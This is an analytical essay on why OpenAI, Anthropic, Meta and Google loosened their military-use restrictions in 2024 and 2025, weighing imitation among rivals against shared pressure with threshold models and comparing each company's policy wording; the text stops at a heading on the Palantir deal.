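# Why AI developers loosened their military-use restrictions in 2024 and 2025

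## Background: why AI companies restricted military use

Several of the largest American AI developers used to have rules or public pledges against military use of their technology. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) dropped such a rule, made an exception to one, or began working with the defence industry.

- 10 January 2024: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rewrote its usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models) and removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept (2024) broke the story two days later.
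- 4 November 2024: Meta opened Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, to US national security agencies and their contractors. Its president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, confirmed the change.
- 7 November 2024: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, joined with Amazon and with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists document review and pattern-finding among the planned uses.
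- 4 December 2024: OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other autonomous systems.
- 4 February 2025: Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, a step that the privacy group behind EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) condemned the next day.

The four companies may have followed one another in loosening their restrictions, or each may have given in separately to the same customer, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It is easier to judge between these explanations after looking at why the restrictions existed, and much of that history took place at Google.

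### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to use software for the first review of drone video. The military had millions of hours of footage and too few analysts to watch it, so in April 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Bob Work, set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team began with 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State, and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". He also said the Pentagon could not build such a system without "commercial partners alongside us".

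Google became one of those partners in September 2017. Gizmodo (2018) reported that many employees found out only in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company. Google answered that the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only", as quoted by Global News. But by April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google leave Maven and announce a policy never to build "warfare technology", as quoted by The New York Times. The protest still matters because of the second demand, which was for a standing rule rather than a decision about one contract.

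Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 signatures in May, and Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported more than 4,000 by May 16. About a dozen people resigned. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Fortune, 2018) reported "dozens", but Gizmodo had talked to several of the people leaving, so its lower figure is probably right. Some of those who resigned thought Google should do no military work, some objected to giving algorithms a part in potentially lethal decisions, and others had concluded that executives no longer listened. Outside the company, the Tech Workers Coalition started its own petition calling on Google, Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work, so some of the protesters wanted an industry-wide norm from early on.

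Google gave way in part. On 7 June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI Principles, and on the same day the head of Google's cloud business, Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that the company would honour the Maven contract but seek no follow-on work. Pichai listed four things Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
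- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

This was much less than the letter had asked for. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare, and Kelleher pointed out that nobody could tell which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". The new wording might not have excluded even Maven, since Google had defended the project entirely on the grounds that the software labelled objects and left the rest to people.

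Four months later Google pulled out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Gizmodo had described the company in May as one of the leading contenders. Google's statement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, gave two reasons: the company could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract called for. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) added a third, that Google had wanted the Pentagon to divide the work among several suppliers instead of choosing one. The principles may have cost Google money, but a company with a poor chance of winning gives up little when it cites its principles, so JEDI is weak evidence of how much the pledge constrained Google.

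The protest is better evidence of why Google made the pledge. Google's leaders had defended Maven for months and changed course only as internal opposition grew. If staff pressure kept the restriction in place, losing that pressure could end it even without competition from a rival. Current and former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that employees' leverage over the company has eroded since 2018.

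### DeepMind's condition of sale

Google already had an older, stricter commitment that it had not published. When it bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's leaders reportedly obtained a promise, which TIME described in August 2024, that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. The closest thing to first-hand confirmation comes from a public lecture in November 2015, where an audience member challenged DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis about the sale. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) records his reply: "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications." He could have meant a contract clause or just an understanding. When Perrigo described it to him as a signed contract in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis did not dispute the description,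 although he denied that he had compromised.

Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put DeepMind's most advanced future technology under the control of an ethics board. According to TIME, the independent board that DeepMind's leaders had hoped for met only once, and Google's AI Principles soon replaced it. The principles tightened the rules for Google as a whole but seem to have loosened them for DeepMind, because they excluded only certain purposes, while the founders' promise had excluded all military use. After DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI team in 2023, Google could sell DeepMind's technology as part of its cloud services, whose customers included the Israeli Ministry of Defense. Google had therefore loosened some of its restrictions well before February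 2025.

### Four instruments

This history involves four instruments. Commentators tend to call them all "bans", which hides large differences in what each one committed a company to.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, alone and at any time | The developer, by limiting or closing accounts | The text, but very little about enforcement |
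| Open-model licence | The developer, when it issues new terms | The developer, through the courts, if it learns of a breach | The text, but not who runs the model or for what |
| Statement of principles | The company's leadership | Nobody formally; staff and the press can embarrass the company | The text, and any edit to it |
| Contract exception | The developer and the customer together | Those two parties | Whatever one of them publishes |

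*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the most thorough survey of the first two. ("Acceptable use policy" is another name for a usage policy, and Meta uses it for Llama's rules.) Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Only seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Google did not, since its promise about weapons was in its AI Principles and not in the rules for its generative AI customers. According to Klyman, developers write these policies without users or outside partners, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. He also found enforcement hard to observe. Google had disclosed that it had never taken enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

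A usage policy is also easy to rewrite. In its changelog for 10 January 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had changed the text "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The removal of the military ban came to light only because a reporter noticed it.

Licences for open models are harder to enforce because the developer hands over the model itself. Anyone can download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run them on a private machine where Meta cannot monitor their use. Klyman adds that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which leaves the legal force of such licences in doubt. Companies with cautious lawyers will probably comply anyway. Meta's licence did not stop researchers in China from adapting an older Llama model for a military application,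 which Meta called "unauthorized" according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. It was most likely to hold back American defence contractors, who had reason to respect it, so an exception was valuable to them even though anyone could download the model for free.

A statement of principles is a company's promise about its own conduct and does not bind its customers. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping its promise. Google also could not easily check its customers' conduct. Several employees told TIME that the company has limited insight into what governments do on its cloud.

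Exceptions are the hardest of the four to study because they let named customers do what the general usage policy forbids without changing the public text. The public may therefore read a ban that does not apply to the customer they have in mind. Klyman worries about a similar gap in the opposite direction, where models seem to come without restrictions but paying customers have agreed to some in private contracts.

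So the five events were different kinds of action. OpenAI edited a usage policy in January 2024, and Google edited a statement of principles a year later. Meta and Anthropic kept their general rules but made exceptions for particular customers. The Anduril partnership came eleven months after OpenAI had dropped its ban. A list of dates alone makes the events look more alike, and so more like copying, than they were.

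### Imitation and common pressure

Imitation here means that one company loosened its rule because a rival did, and would not otherwise have done so at that time. A company that would have loosened its rule in 2026 anyway, but did so in 2024 because a competitor had, counts as an imitator. Common pressure means an outside change that pushes several companies the same way, whatever their rivals do.

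Imitation could work in at least two ways. A company that keeps its ban can lose contracts to competitors, which gives it a financial reason to follow them. It can also defend dropping the ban by saying that others already have, a defense the first company lacked when it faced press attention and staff anger. Nolan noticed this in 2026, when Google accepted Pentagon terms that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted. Unlike in 2018, Google could argue that it was hardly the only one. That doesn't show Google signed for this reason, and it might have signed anyway.

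Shared pressures could also have led each company to loosen its restrictions independently of the others. Possible pressures include growing military demand for language models, fear of China, and a new administration in Washington. EPIC, for instance, remarked that Google's change came shortly after President Trump overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.

The two explanations can both be true. Suppose the Pentagon's interest made every developer want to loosen its restrictions, but none wanted to be first. Outside pressure would then explain why they all moved in the same direction, and the first mover would explain the timing. Or suppose a government buyer got one supplier to agree, then used that agreement to press the next. The pressure would come from the buyer, but the rival's concession would make it effective. Mixed cases like these seem to me at least as likely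 as cases where only one explanation holds, so evidence for one explanation is not automatically evidence against the other.

### Why the answer matters for a race to the top

Much of the case for voluntary safety commitments rests on the hope of a race to the top, in which one company adopts a stricter practice and its rivals follow because customers, staff or regulators come to expect it. Anthropic's leaders in particular have argued for their company's existence partly in these terms. But a company that strengthens its safeguards in response to a rival may also weaken them when a rival does, which is called downward matching.

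If AI companies loosened their restrictions in 2024 and 2025 to match their rivals, voluntary norms can look solid for years while every company follows them, then collapse after one company abandons them. Those that follow it may include companies that were content with the old rule. Military work makes this worse because loosening a restriction brings in contracts, whereas matching a rival's stricter rule means turning revenue away. A company therefore needs another reason to tighten its rules, such as concern for its reputation or pressure from its own engineers.

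Some evidence suggests that developers copy restrictions from each other, but it comes mostly from outside the leading companies. Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face use the licence Meta wrote for Llama 2, including its restrictions. When he measured how often pairs of policies agreed across his 127 categories, the policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among those least like the rest, partly because they prohibited the most. The measure combines weapons with topics such as spam and plagiarism, so it cannot show whether any of the four took its military rule from another. But it suggests that by 2024 the leading companies had not settled on a common standard that one of them could then break.

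If AI companies loosened their restrictions because of a common pressure, the hope of a race to the top would face a different problem. A company with strong enough reasons could keep its restrictions alone, since it would not be reacting to its rivals' choices, but for the same reason its example might not influence them. If companies loosen only because others do, an agreement among them could in principle prevent it, provided each trusted the rest to comply. Such an agreement would do much less against a pressure on all of them at once, especially if that pressure came from the government, which would otherwise be the natural body to enforce the agreement.

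## How imitation can be told from a shared cause

Four rival companies loosened their military rules within thirteen months. They may have copied one another, but the same changes could have come at about the same times if each company had ignored the others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, takes an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas together when a shower begins because they all want to stay dry. Granovetter adds that some of them surely do it partly because the people around them have. Someone who saw only the umbrellas going up couldn't tell whether anyone was imitating the others.

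Economists and statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, mostly by studying classrooms, villages and groups of friends. Their results are discouraging for anyone who has only a list of events, but they suggest what other evidence to look for.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), he asked whether a researcher who observes a group's behaviour can infer whether the group's average behaviour influences its members. He found that this is impossible unless the researcher already knows each person's reference group, meaning the people whose behaviour might influence theirs. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared the researcher to someone watching a person and a mirror image move together. An observer who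 knew nothing about optics could watch forever without learning whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

A little algebra shows why more watching does not help. The equation below simplifies one from the working paper behind the article, Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*:

y = βm + γz

Here y is how far a company loosens its rules, m is the average loosening in its group, and z is the outside pressure on it. The number β measures imitation, and γ measures how strongly companies respond to pressure. If every company faces the same pressure, they all loosen by the same amount, so m equals y. Solving for y (with β below 1) gives:

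y = γz / (1 − β)

Suppose the pressure z is 4. If γ is 1 and β is 0.5, each company loosens by 8, and imitation has doubled the effect of the pressure. If γ is 2 and β is 0, each company also loosens by 8, but without imitation. Observing more companies under the same pressure would give the same result in both cases, so it could not show whether the companies imitated each other.

Differences in pressure within the group would help to measure γ. Measuring β would require several separate groups of rivals under different average pressures, but there is only one group of leading American AI developers. Within a single group, the influence of the average can't be distinguished from a general willingness to loosen restrictions.

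It is unclear which companies were watching one another. Google sells cloud computing as well as AI models, so its executives may have been watching Amazon and Microsoft more closely than OpenAI. Anyone who assumes that the four companies were watching one another has already assumed part of the case for imitation.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? It lists several reasons why a boy called Ian might follow his friend Joey. Joey's example may have inspired him. They may have become friends because they both love thrills. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Holding Joey back makes Ian less likely to jump if Ian is copying him,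 but makes no difference if the bridge is collapsing.

The shared love of thrills is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates it with two students, Pat and Lee, who became friends because of recent injuries that also changed their weight. An observer who did not know about the injuries might conclude that weight gain had spread from one to the other. AI companies also have much in common. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the leading developers recruit from the same small pool of researchers. The traits that made them close rivals could also have made them respond alike to the Pentagon's requests.

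Knowing which company moved first does not show whether the others imitated it. Suppose OpenAI's change in January 2024 reflected a hidden willingness to sell to armed forces, and Anthropic's leaders shared it. OpenAI's decision would then help to predict Anthropic's even if nobody at Anthropic cared what OpenAI did. Shalizi and Thomas found a similar problem with a test for influence used in research on obesity among friends. The test relied on one-sided friendships, because a person who names someone as a friend should be more open to influence than the friend who does not name them back. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and found the same asymmetry. Statistical controls are not reliable either. In one study they discuss, the researchers matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics, and a characteristic missing from the list could still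 have produced some of the apparent influence. Such matching cannot work with only four companies.

### Why companies copy one another

Companies copy each other for different reasons, and some of those reasons would leave evidence that a list of dates doesn't show. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of imitation into two groups. In rivalry-based theories, a company copies a competitor to keep up with it or to reduce competition between them. In information-based theories, a company copies another because it thinks the other knows something it doesn't.

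*Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999), an earlier study by the same two researchers, shows how one might tell these apart. It looked at new products in the Japanese soft-drink industry, where companies copied each other quickly. Suntory followed a smaller producer into honey drinks in 1986, and 28 firms introduced one in 1989. The researchers reasoned that a company seeking information would follow larger firms, while a company protecting its position would follow firms like itself. They found that companies entering a new kind of drink tended to follow larger competitors, while companies adding to an established category often matched competitors with similar resources.

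Military work was a new market for most AI developers in 2024, so by analogy information may have mattered more at first. A company could not know how much the Pentagon would buy, or whether its engineers would protest as Google's had in 2018. A company copying for information would probably have waited to see how the first mover fared, and would have moved sooner if the protests were small and the contracts large. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* separates three kinds of copying: doing what many others do, doing what a certain type of organisation does, and doing what turned out well for others. It found that organisations kept copying what had turned out well only when the outcomes were highly visible. When a company edits its usage policy without announcing it, others can learn little from the change until customers or staff react.

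A company trying to keep up with a competitor has less reason to wait, since a rival that gets onto the Pentagon's networks early may be hard to replace. It would follow its closest competitor, probably soon after that competitor won business, and make an offer to the same agencies. Its internal sales documents would mention lost or threatened contracts.

Companies can also copy one another to avoid blame. Asaba and Lieberman note that managers are seldom fired for making the same mistake as their rivals. A company with this motive needs respectable examples, and it hardly matters whether they come from direct competitors or whether the military work proved profitable. It would tend to loosen its restrictions after several others had, and its executives would have good reason to mention those companies in public. A company that copied to protect its sales might prefer to talk about national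 security.

*The iron cage revisited*, a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), gives a broader account, describing three processes that make organisations alike. Mimetic change is copying, usually under uncertainty, while coercive change comes from bodies that organisations depend on, above all the state, and normative change comes from shared professional training and standards. Only the mimetic process is imitation, since the other two are forms of common pressure.

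The soft-drink industry also had a common pressure whose effects are easy to mistake for copying. Convenience stores sold about a third of the drinks, asked manufacturers for new products, and rearranged their shelves every March and September, so many new drinks appeared in those two months. Some were surely copies, but the stores' schedule determined their timing. The Pentagon has its own budgets, procurement rounds and deadlines, so companies competing for the same programme will tend to change their rules at around the same time.

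### A threshold model

Granovetter's model makes the difference between the two explanations precise. He defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then joins in. In his example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends after one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

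The same reasoning works for companies. Let v be the benefit of loosening a military restriction, in contracts and political goodwill. Let c be the cost to a particular company, in staff anger and damage to its reputation, when no rival has loosened. Each rival that has already loosened lowers that cost by d. With n such rivals, a company loosens when:

v ≥ c − dn

The number d combines every motive for copying, including the fear of losing business to a rival and the comfort of not being alone. In an example with four companies, A, B, C and D, the costs are 4, 5, 6 and 7.

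| Situation | v | d | Companies that loosen | If A never loosens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | 4 | 1 | A, B, C and D | None of the others |
| Strong demand | 7 | 0 | A, B, C and D | B, C and D anyway |
| Some of each | 5 | 0.5 | A, B and C | Only B |

In the chain reaction, the benefit of loosening is 4, and each company that loosens lowers the cost for the others by 1. A loosens first because its cost is also 4. That lowers B's cost from 5 to 4, so B loosens too. C follows when its cost has fallen from 6 to 4, and D follows when its cost has fallen from 7 to 4. Every company after A loosens only because others have. Without A, B's cost would stay at 5, so B would keep its restrictions, and C and D would keep theirs.

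With strong demand, the benefit of loosening is at least as large as the downside for every company from the beginning, so the other three would loosen even without A. All four companies loosen in both situations. The situations differ only in what would have happened without A, which nobody can observe once A has loosened.

When both imitation and a shared cause are at work, A and B loosen because of outside demand. Their examples lower C's cost from 6 to 5, which is just enough for C to loosen too, while D still faces a cost of 5.5 and keeps its restrictions. C would not have loosened unless both A and B had, so it would be wrong to describe the whole group either as imitators or as companies under common pressure.

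The chain reaction is also fragile in the same way as Granovetter's riot. If B's cost were 5.5 instead of 5, B would keep its restrictions after A loosened its own, and so would C and D. Slightly stronger misgivings at one company would reduce the number that loosen from four to one. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", so four loosened restrictions do not show that executives at all four companies had become keen on military work. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with turning attention from the average level of interest in a group to how that interest is distributed.

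Steadily growing demand can lead companies to loosen their restrictions one after another, so a drawn-out sequence does not prove imitation. Suppose d is 0 and the benefit rises by one unit each quarter, from 4 to 7. A loosens in the first quarter, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. A chain reaction in which each company takes a quarter to respond produces the same dates.

Imitation can also change only the timing of a decision. If the benefit still rises but d is 1, and each company responds to what its rivals did in earlier quarters, C loosens in the second quarter and D in the third. Each would have loosened one quarter later without imitation.

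### Rules that mention rivals

Outsiders cannot normally see d, but some AI companies have come close to writing it down. Their safety frameworks set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous, and include clauses on what happens if a rival does less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. The company also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

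OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version published the day Google removed its weapons pledge, adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's framework is less direct. Its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which becomes less likely once a rival's model can do the same.

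None of the four companies' military restrictions contained such a clause. OpenAI's old usage policy and Meta's acceptable use policy simply listed military uses as prohibited. Anthropic's exceptions depended on the government customer and its legal authority. Google's 2018 principles allowed for change, but only as the company's experience grew.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that a safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon protects fewer people if a rival's model will provide that help anyway, whereas a promise not to build weapons is largely about a company's own conduct. A rival's decision to build weapons doesn't obviously release the company from that promise. So the safety clauses show that these companies accept, in principle, loosening safeguards to match a rival, but not that they did this for military work. The lack of a military clause isn't strong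 evidence against imitation either, since a company that can rewrite its usage policy at any time doesn't need a clause permitting it.

### What evidence could separate the explanations

The order of events can rule out imitation when a company neither knew about nor expected another's decision, but it is weak evidence that imitation occurred. Granovetter warns against inferring each actor's threshold from its place in the sequence, with the first mover assigned a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, and so on. He calls this procedure "tautological". It would fit the four AI companies perfectly, but it would have fitted just as well if Google had gone first and OpenAI last.

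Lead time, the time a company needs to prepare a change before announcing it, can help distinguish imitation from a shared cause, particularly when it is longer than the gap between two companies' announcements. Companies take time to negotiate a partnership or get a model onto a classified network (a government computer system cleared for secret data). If one company announces such a deal days after a rival's announcement, it almost certainly began work before that announcement. It may still have known what the rival was planning, since the Pentagon talks to several suppliers and has an interest in telling each what the others have agreed to. A gap of several months is harder to interpret, because cautious imitation and slowly growing demand could explain it equally well.

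Companies' statements about why they changed their policies can help. Manski's working paper lists people's statements about why they act as one of three sources of evidence on social influence, alongside controlled experiments and observed behaviour. No one is going to run a controlled experiment here. Public references to rivals are only suggestive, because an executive may cite a competitor to justify a decision made on other grounds. Silence about rivals is also weak evidence, since few companies like to admit that they copied. A private document written before the decision would be much stronger evidence. If a board paper recommended keeping the ban until a rival dropped its own, and the company then dropped its ban when the rival did, that would come close to settling the question for that company.

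Companies that faced the same demand for military AI but did not compete with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google can serve as a comparison group. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study that used this idea. Its researchers found a third party who shared the relevant similarities with the person in question but could not have influenced them. Any apparent influence from the third party had to come from the similarities, so the researchers counted only influence beyond that amount as real. If the comparison companies moved towards defence work at about the same time as the AI developers, common pressure was probably enough to explain much of the change. The comparison is imperfect because everyone reads the news, and a company that wants to justify a change can point to a similar one in another industry.

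A company's refusal to loosen its restrictions comes closest to a direct test of imitation, because it shows what rivals do without that company's example. If OpenAI had publicly kept its ban through 2024 and the others had then kept theirs, the case for imitation would be strong. Instead, the refusal came from Anthropic in 2026, after the companies had already loosened their restrictions. When companies imitate one another, a refusal by the first can stop the rest from following, but a refusal after the others have moved cannot. A late refusal can even make rivals more willing, because a customer that loses one supplier may offer more to the next. If rivals go ahead despite Anthropic's refusal, their decision in 2026 did not depend on Anthropic's agreement, but an earlier example could still have influenced them in 2024.

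Four companies are too few to estimate how strongly AI developers influence one another in general. Testing a threshold model properly takes several groups. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who estimated women's thresholds for adopting family planning from 18 Korean villages, then used the results to predict what happened in five others. The AI industry is only one group, with four members, and we cannot observe what the others would have done without OpenAI.

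A narrower question is more likely to be answerable. Manski recommends starting with what the data alone can establish, which is often a range, and narrowing it only with defensible assumptions. Before any assumptions are made, the range is that between zero and three of the four companies imitated another, since the first to move had none of the others to copy. Narrowing it requires examining each company separately.

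## What each company's rules said before and after

If Anthropic had no ban on military use, it could not have followed OpenAI in dropping one, although it could still have followed OpenAI into military work. The wording of each company's rules therefore limits how it could have imitated its rivals. Press summaries have often made the rules sound more alike than they were.

OpenAI and Meta had rules against military use, so an army that used a chatbot to sort out its payroll would have broken them. Google's pledge covered weapons and some surveillance but left other military work open, as did Anthropic's policy of June 2024.

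### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm". According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, the examples under that heading included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The heading was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated that February. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* has screenshots of the page before and after the change. Under the new version, customers could not "use our service to harm yourself or others". OpenAI's examples of such harm included developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of computer systems.

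The scope of the old ban was unclear. It listed "military and warfare" under a heading about physical harm, which could mean either that it covered only dangerous military work or that OpenAI considered all military work dangerous. OpenAI doesn't seem to have decided which it meant. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, a spokesperson said it "was not clear" whether the old wording allowed projects like OpenAI's cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2023, the company had also declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

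Both versions prohibited customers from designing missiles. A supply office that used ChatGPT to process procurement orders would probably have broken the old policy but not the new one. Some US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The hardest cases are systems that help an army fight but are arguably not weapons themselves, such as a program that picks which building to bomb. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for work on "operational infrastructures". She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command and control systems around it.

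OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but confirmed that armed forces, like everyone else, could not use the models to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. The weapons clause was now slightly broader than the old example, which mentioned only development. OpenAI (2024) summarised the policy that October, writing that nobody could use its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". The summary left out the use of weapons, but that may mean little, since a ban on harming people would cover most uses of a weapon.

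### The Anduril partnership

OpenAI's December 2024 deal with Anduril tested what remained of these rules. *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, a press release carried by ASDNews, describes a plan to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defence systems and its Lattice software. The companies would train models on Anduril's data about drone attacks and use them to combine urgent information quickly and reduce human operators' work. The stated aim, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, was to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time".

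Detecting and assessing a drone fits the January wording. Responding to one is harder to reconcile with it, because an army may shoot the drone down, which means using a weapon and destroying property. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) has no entry between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025, so the partnership must have relied on either an interpretation of the existing text or an unpublished exception.

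OpenAI could have argued that its models only supplied information and that other equipment, or a human operator, did the shooting. The distinction is reasonable for a general chatbot that an operator happens to use. It is less convincing for a model that engineers have trained on drone-attack data for use in an air-defence system, because that training looks a lot like helping to develop the system.

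One could also argue that the policy wasn't about harm done in defending soldiers from attack. This is closest to how OpenAI presented the deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the partnership would help protect American military personnel, and the values OpenAI had published in October included protecting people from harm. But the usage policy had no exception for self-defence. The press release also lists "legacy manned platforms" among the threats to American forces, so the people harmed could conceivably include those aboard an attacking aircraft.

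OpenAI's work with Anduril may have been acceptable in 2024 because it was defensive, but the company later rejected defence as the dividing line. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI argues that the same capability may count as offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context, and it does not rule out offensive operations.

A private exception is also possible, but it fits less well with OpenAI's October statement, which described a formal review of each proposed national security use for "alignment with both our policies and our values". Reviewers checking for that alignment would apply the usage policy rather than waive it.

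### OpenAI's later revisions

OpenAI's rules have since become stricter for customers who lack its permission. The January 2025 revision clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws", according to the changelog. The October 2025 version prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use" and named conventional weapons. It also prohibited national security or intelligence work "without our review and approval", and automated high-stakes decisions about national security without human review. By the end of 2025, an intelligence contractor would have needed approval to use ChatGPT even for a routine task that required none in 2024.

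OpenAI's rules are looser for customers with permission. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow the company to grant partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" but do not list those restrictions. Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI still will not support mass domestic surveillance, or decisions about the use of force made without "appropriate human judgment". That judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", so people may instead decide in advance what kind of target a system can attack, where and for how long. Help with choosing targets is allowed but gets closer scrutiny. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in a letter that May that its Pentagon contract also bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

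In under three years, OpenAI went from a general ban on military work to case-by-case approval of military customers. Anthropic had allowed for individual arrangements with governments since at least June 2024.

### Whether Anthropic ever had a military ban

According to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all "removed their restrictions on military and defense applications" in 2024. That describes OpenAI's change fairly well, although OpenAI kept its weapons rule, but it does not fit Anthropic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, has no general rule against military customers or military work. It uses the word "military" only once, in a rule against interfering with military bases.

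Two other rules did limit what an army could do with Claude. One barred customers from using it to produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons or other systems designed to hurt or kill people. The other barred targeting or tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and its list of banned uses included "battlefield management applications" alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. Anthropic seems to have been worried about AI that finds and follows people. The wording leaves unclear whether software that tracked only tanks or supply trucks would have broken the rule.

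The June policy replaced an earlier one, so it is not evidence of what Anthropic's rules were in 2023. The weapons rule that Klyman found in Anthropic's policy in April 2024 is much narrower than a military ban. Unless an earlier policy is found that contained a general ban, it is more accurate to say that Anthropic made exceptions to narrower rules than that it removed such a ban.

Anthropic announced those exceptions in June 2024, when it offered two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, to intelligence agencies and other government customers through Amazon's cloud. Its usage policy allowed it to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the contract terms and safeguards adequate. Under the exceptions, selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic gave these examples:

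- combating human trafficking;
- identifying covert campaigns of influence or sabotage;
- warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

The rules against disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons" still applied to these agencies. (The policy's own weapons clause does not mention use, but its ban on facilitating violence probably covers it.) The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the level Anthropic had assigned to all the models it had released by then.

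Intelligence agencies needed an exception because of the rule about tracking people. Their analysts read intercepted messages and study people's movements, almost never with consent, and the general policy prohibited much of this for all customers. In June 2024, Anthropic mainly relaxed a restriction on surveillance.

### What the Palantir deal changed

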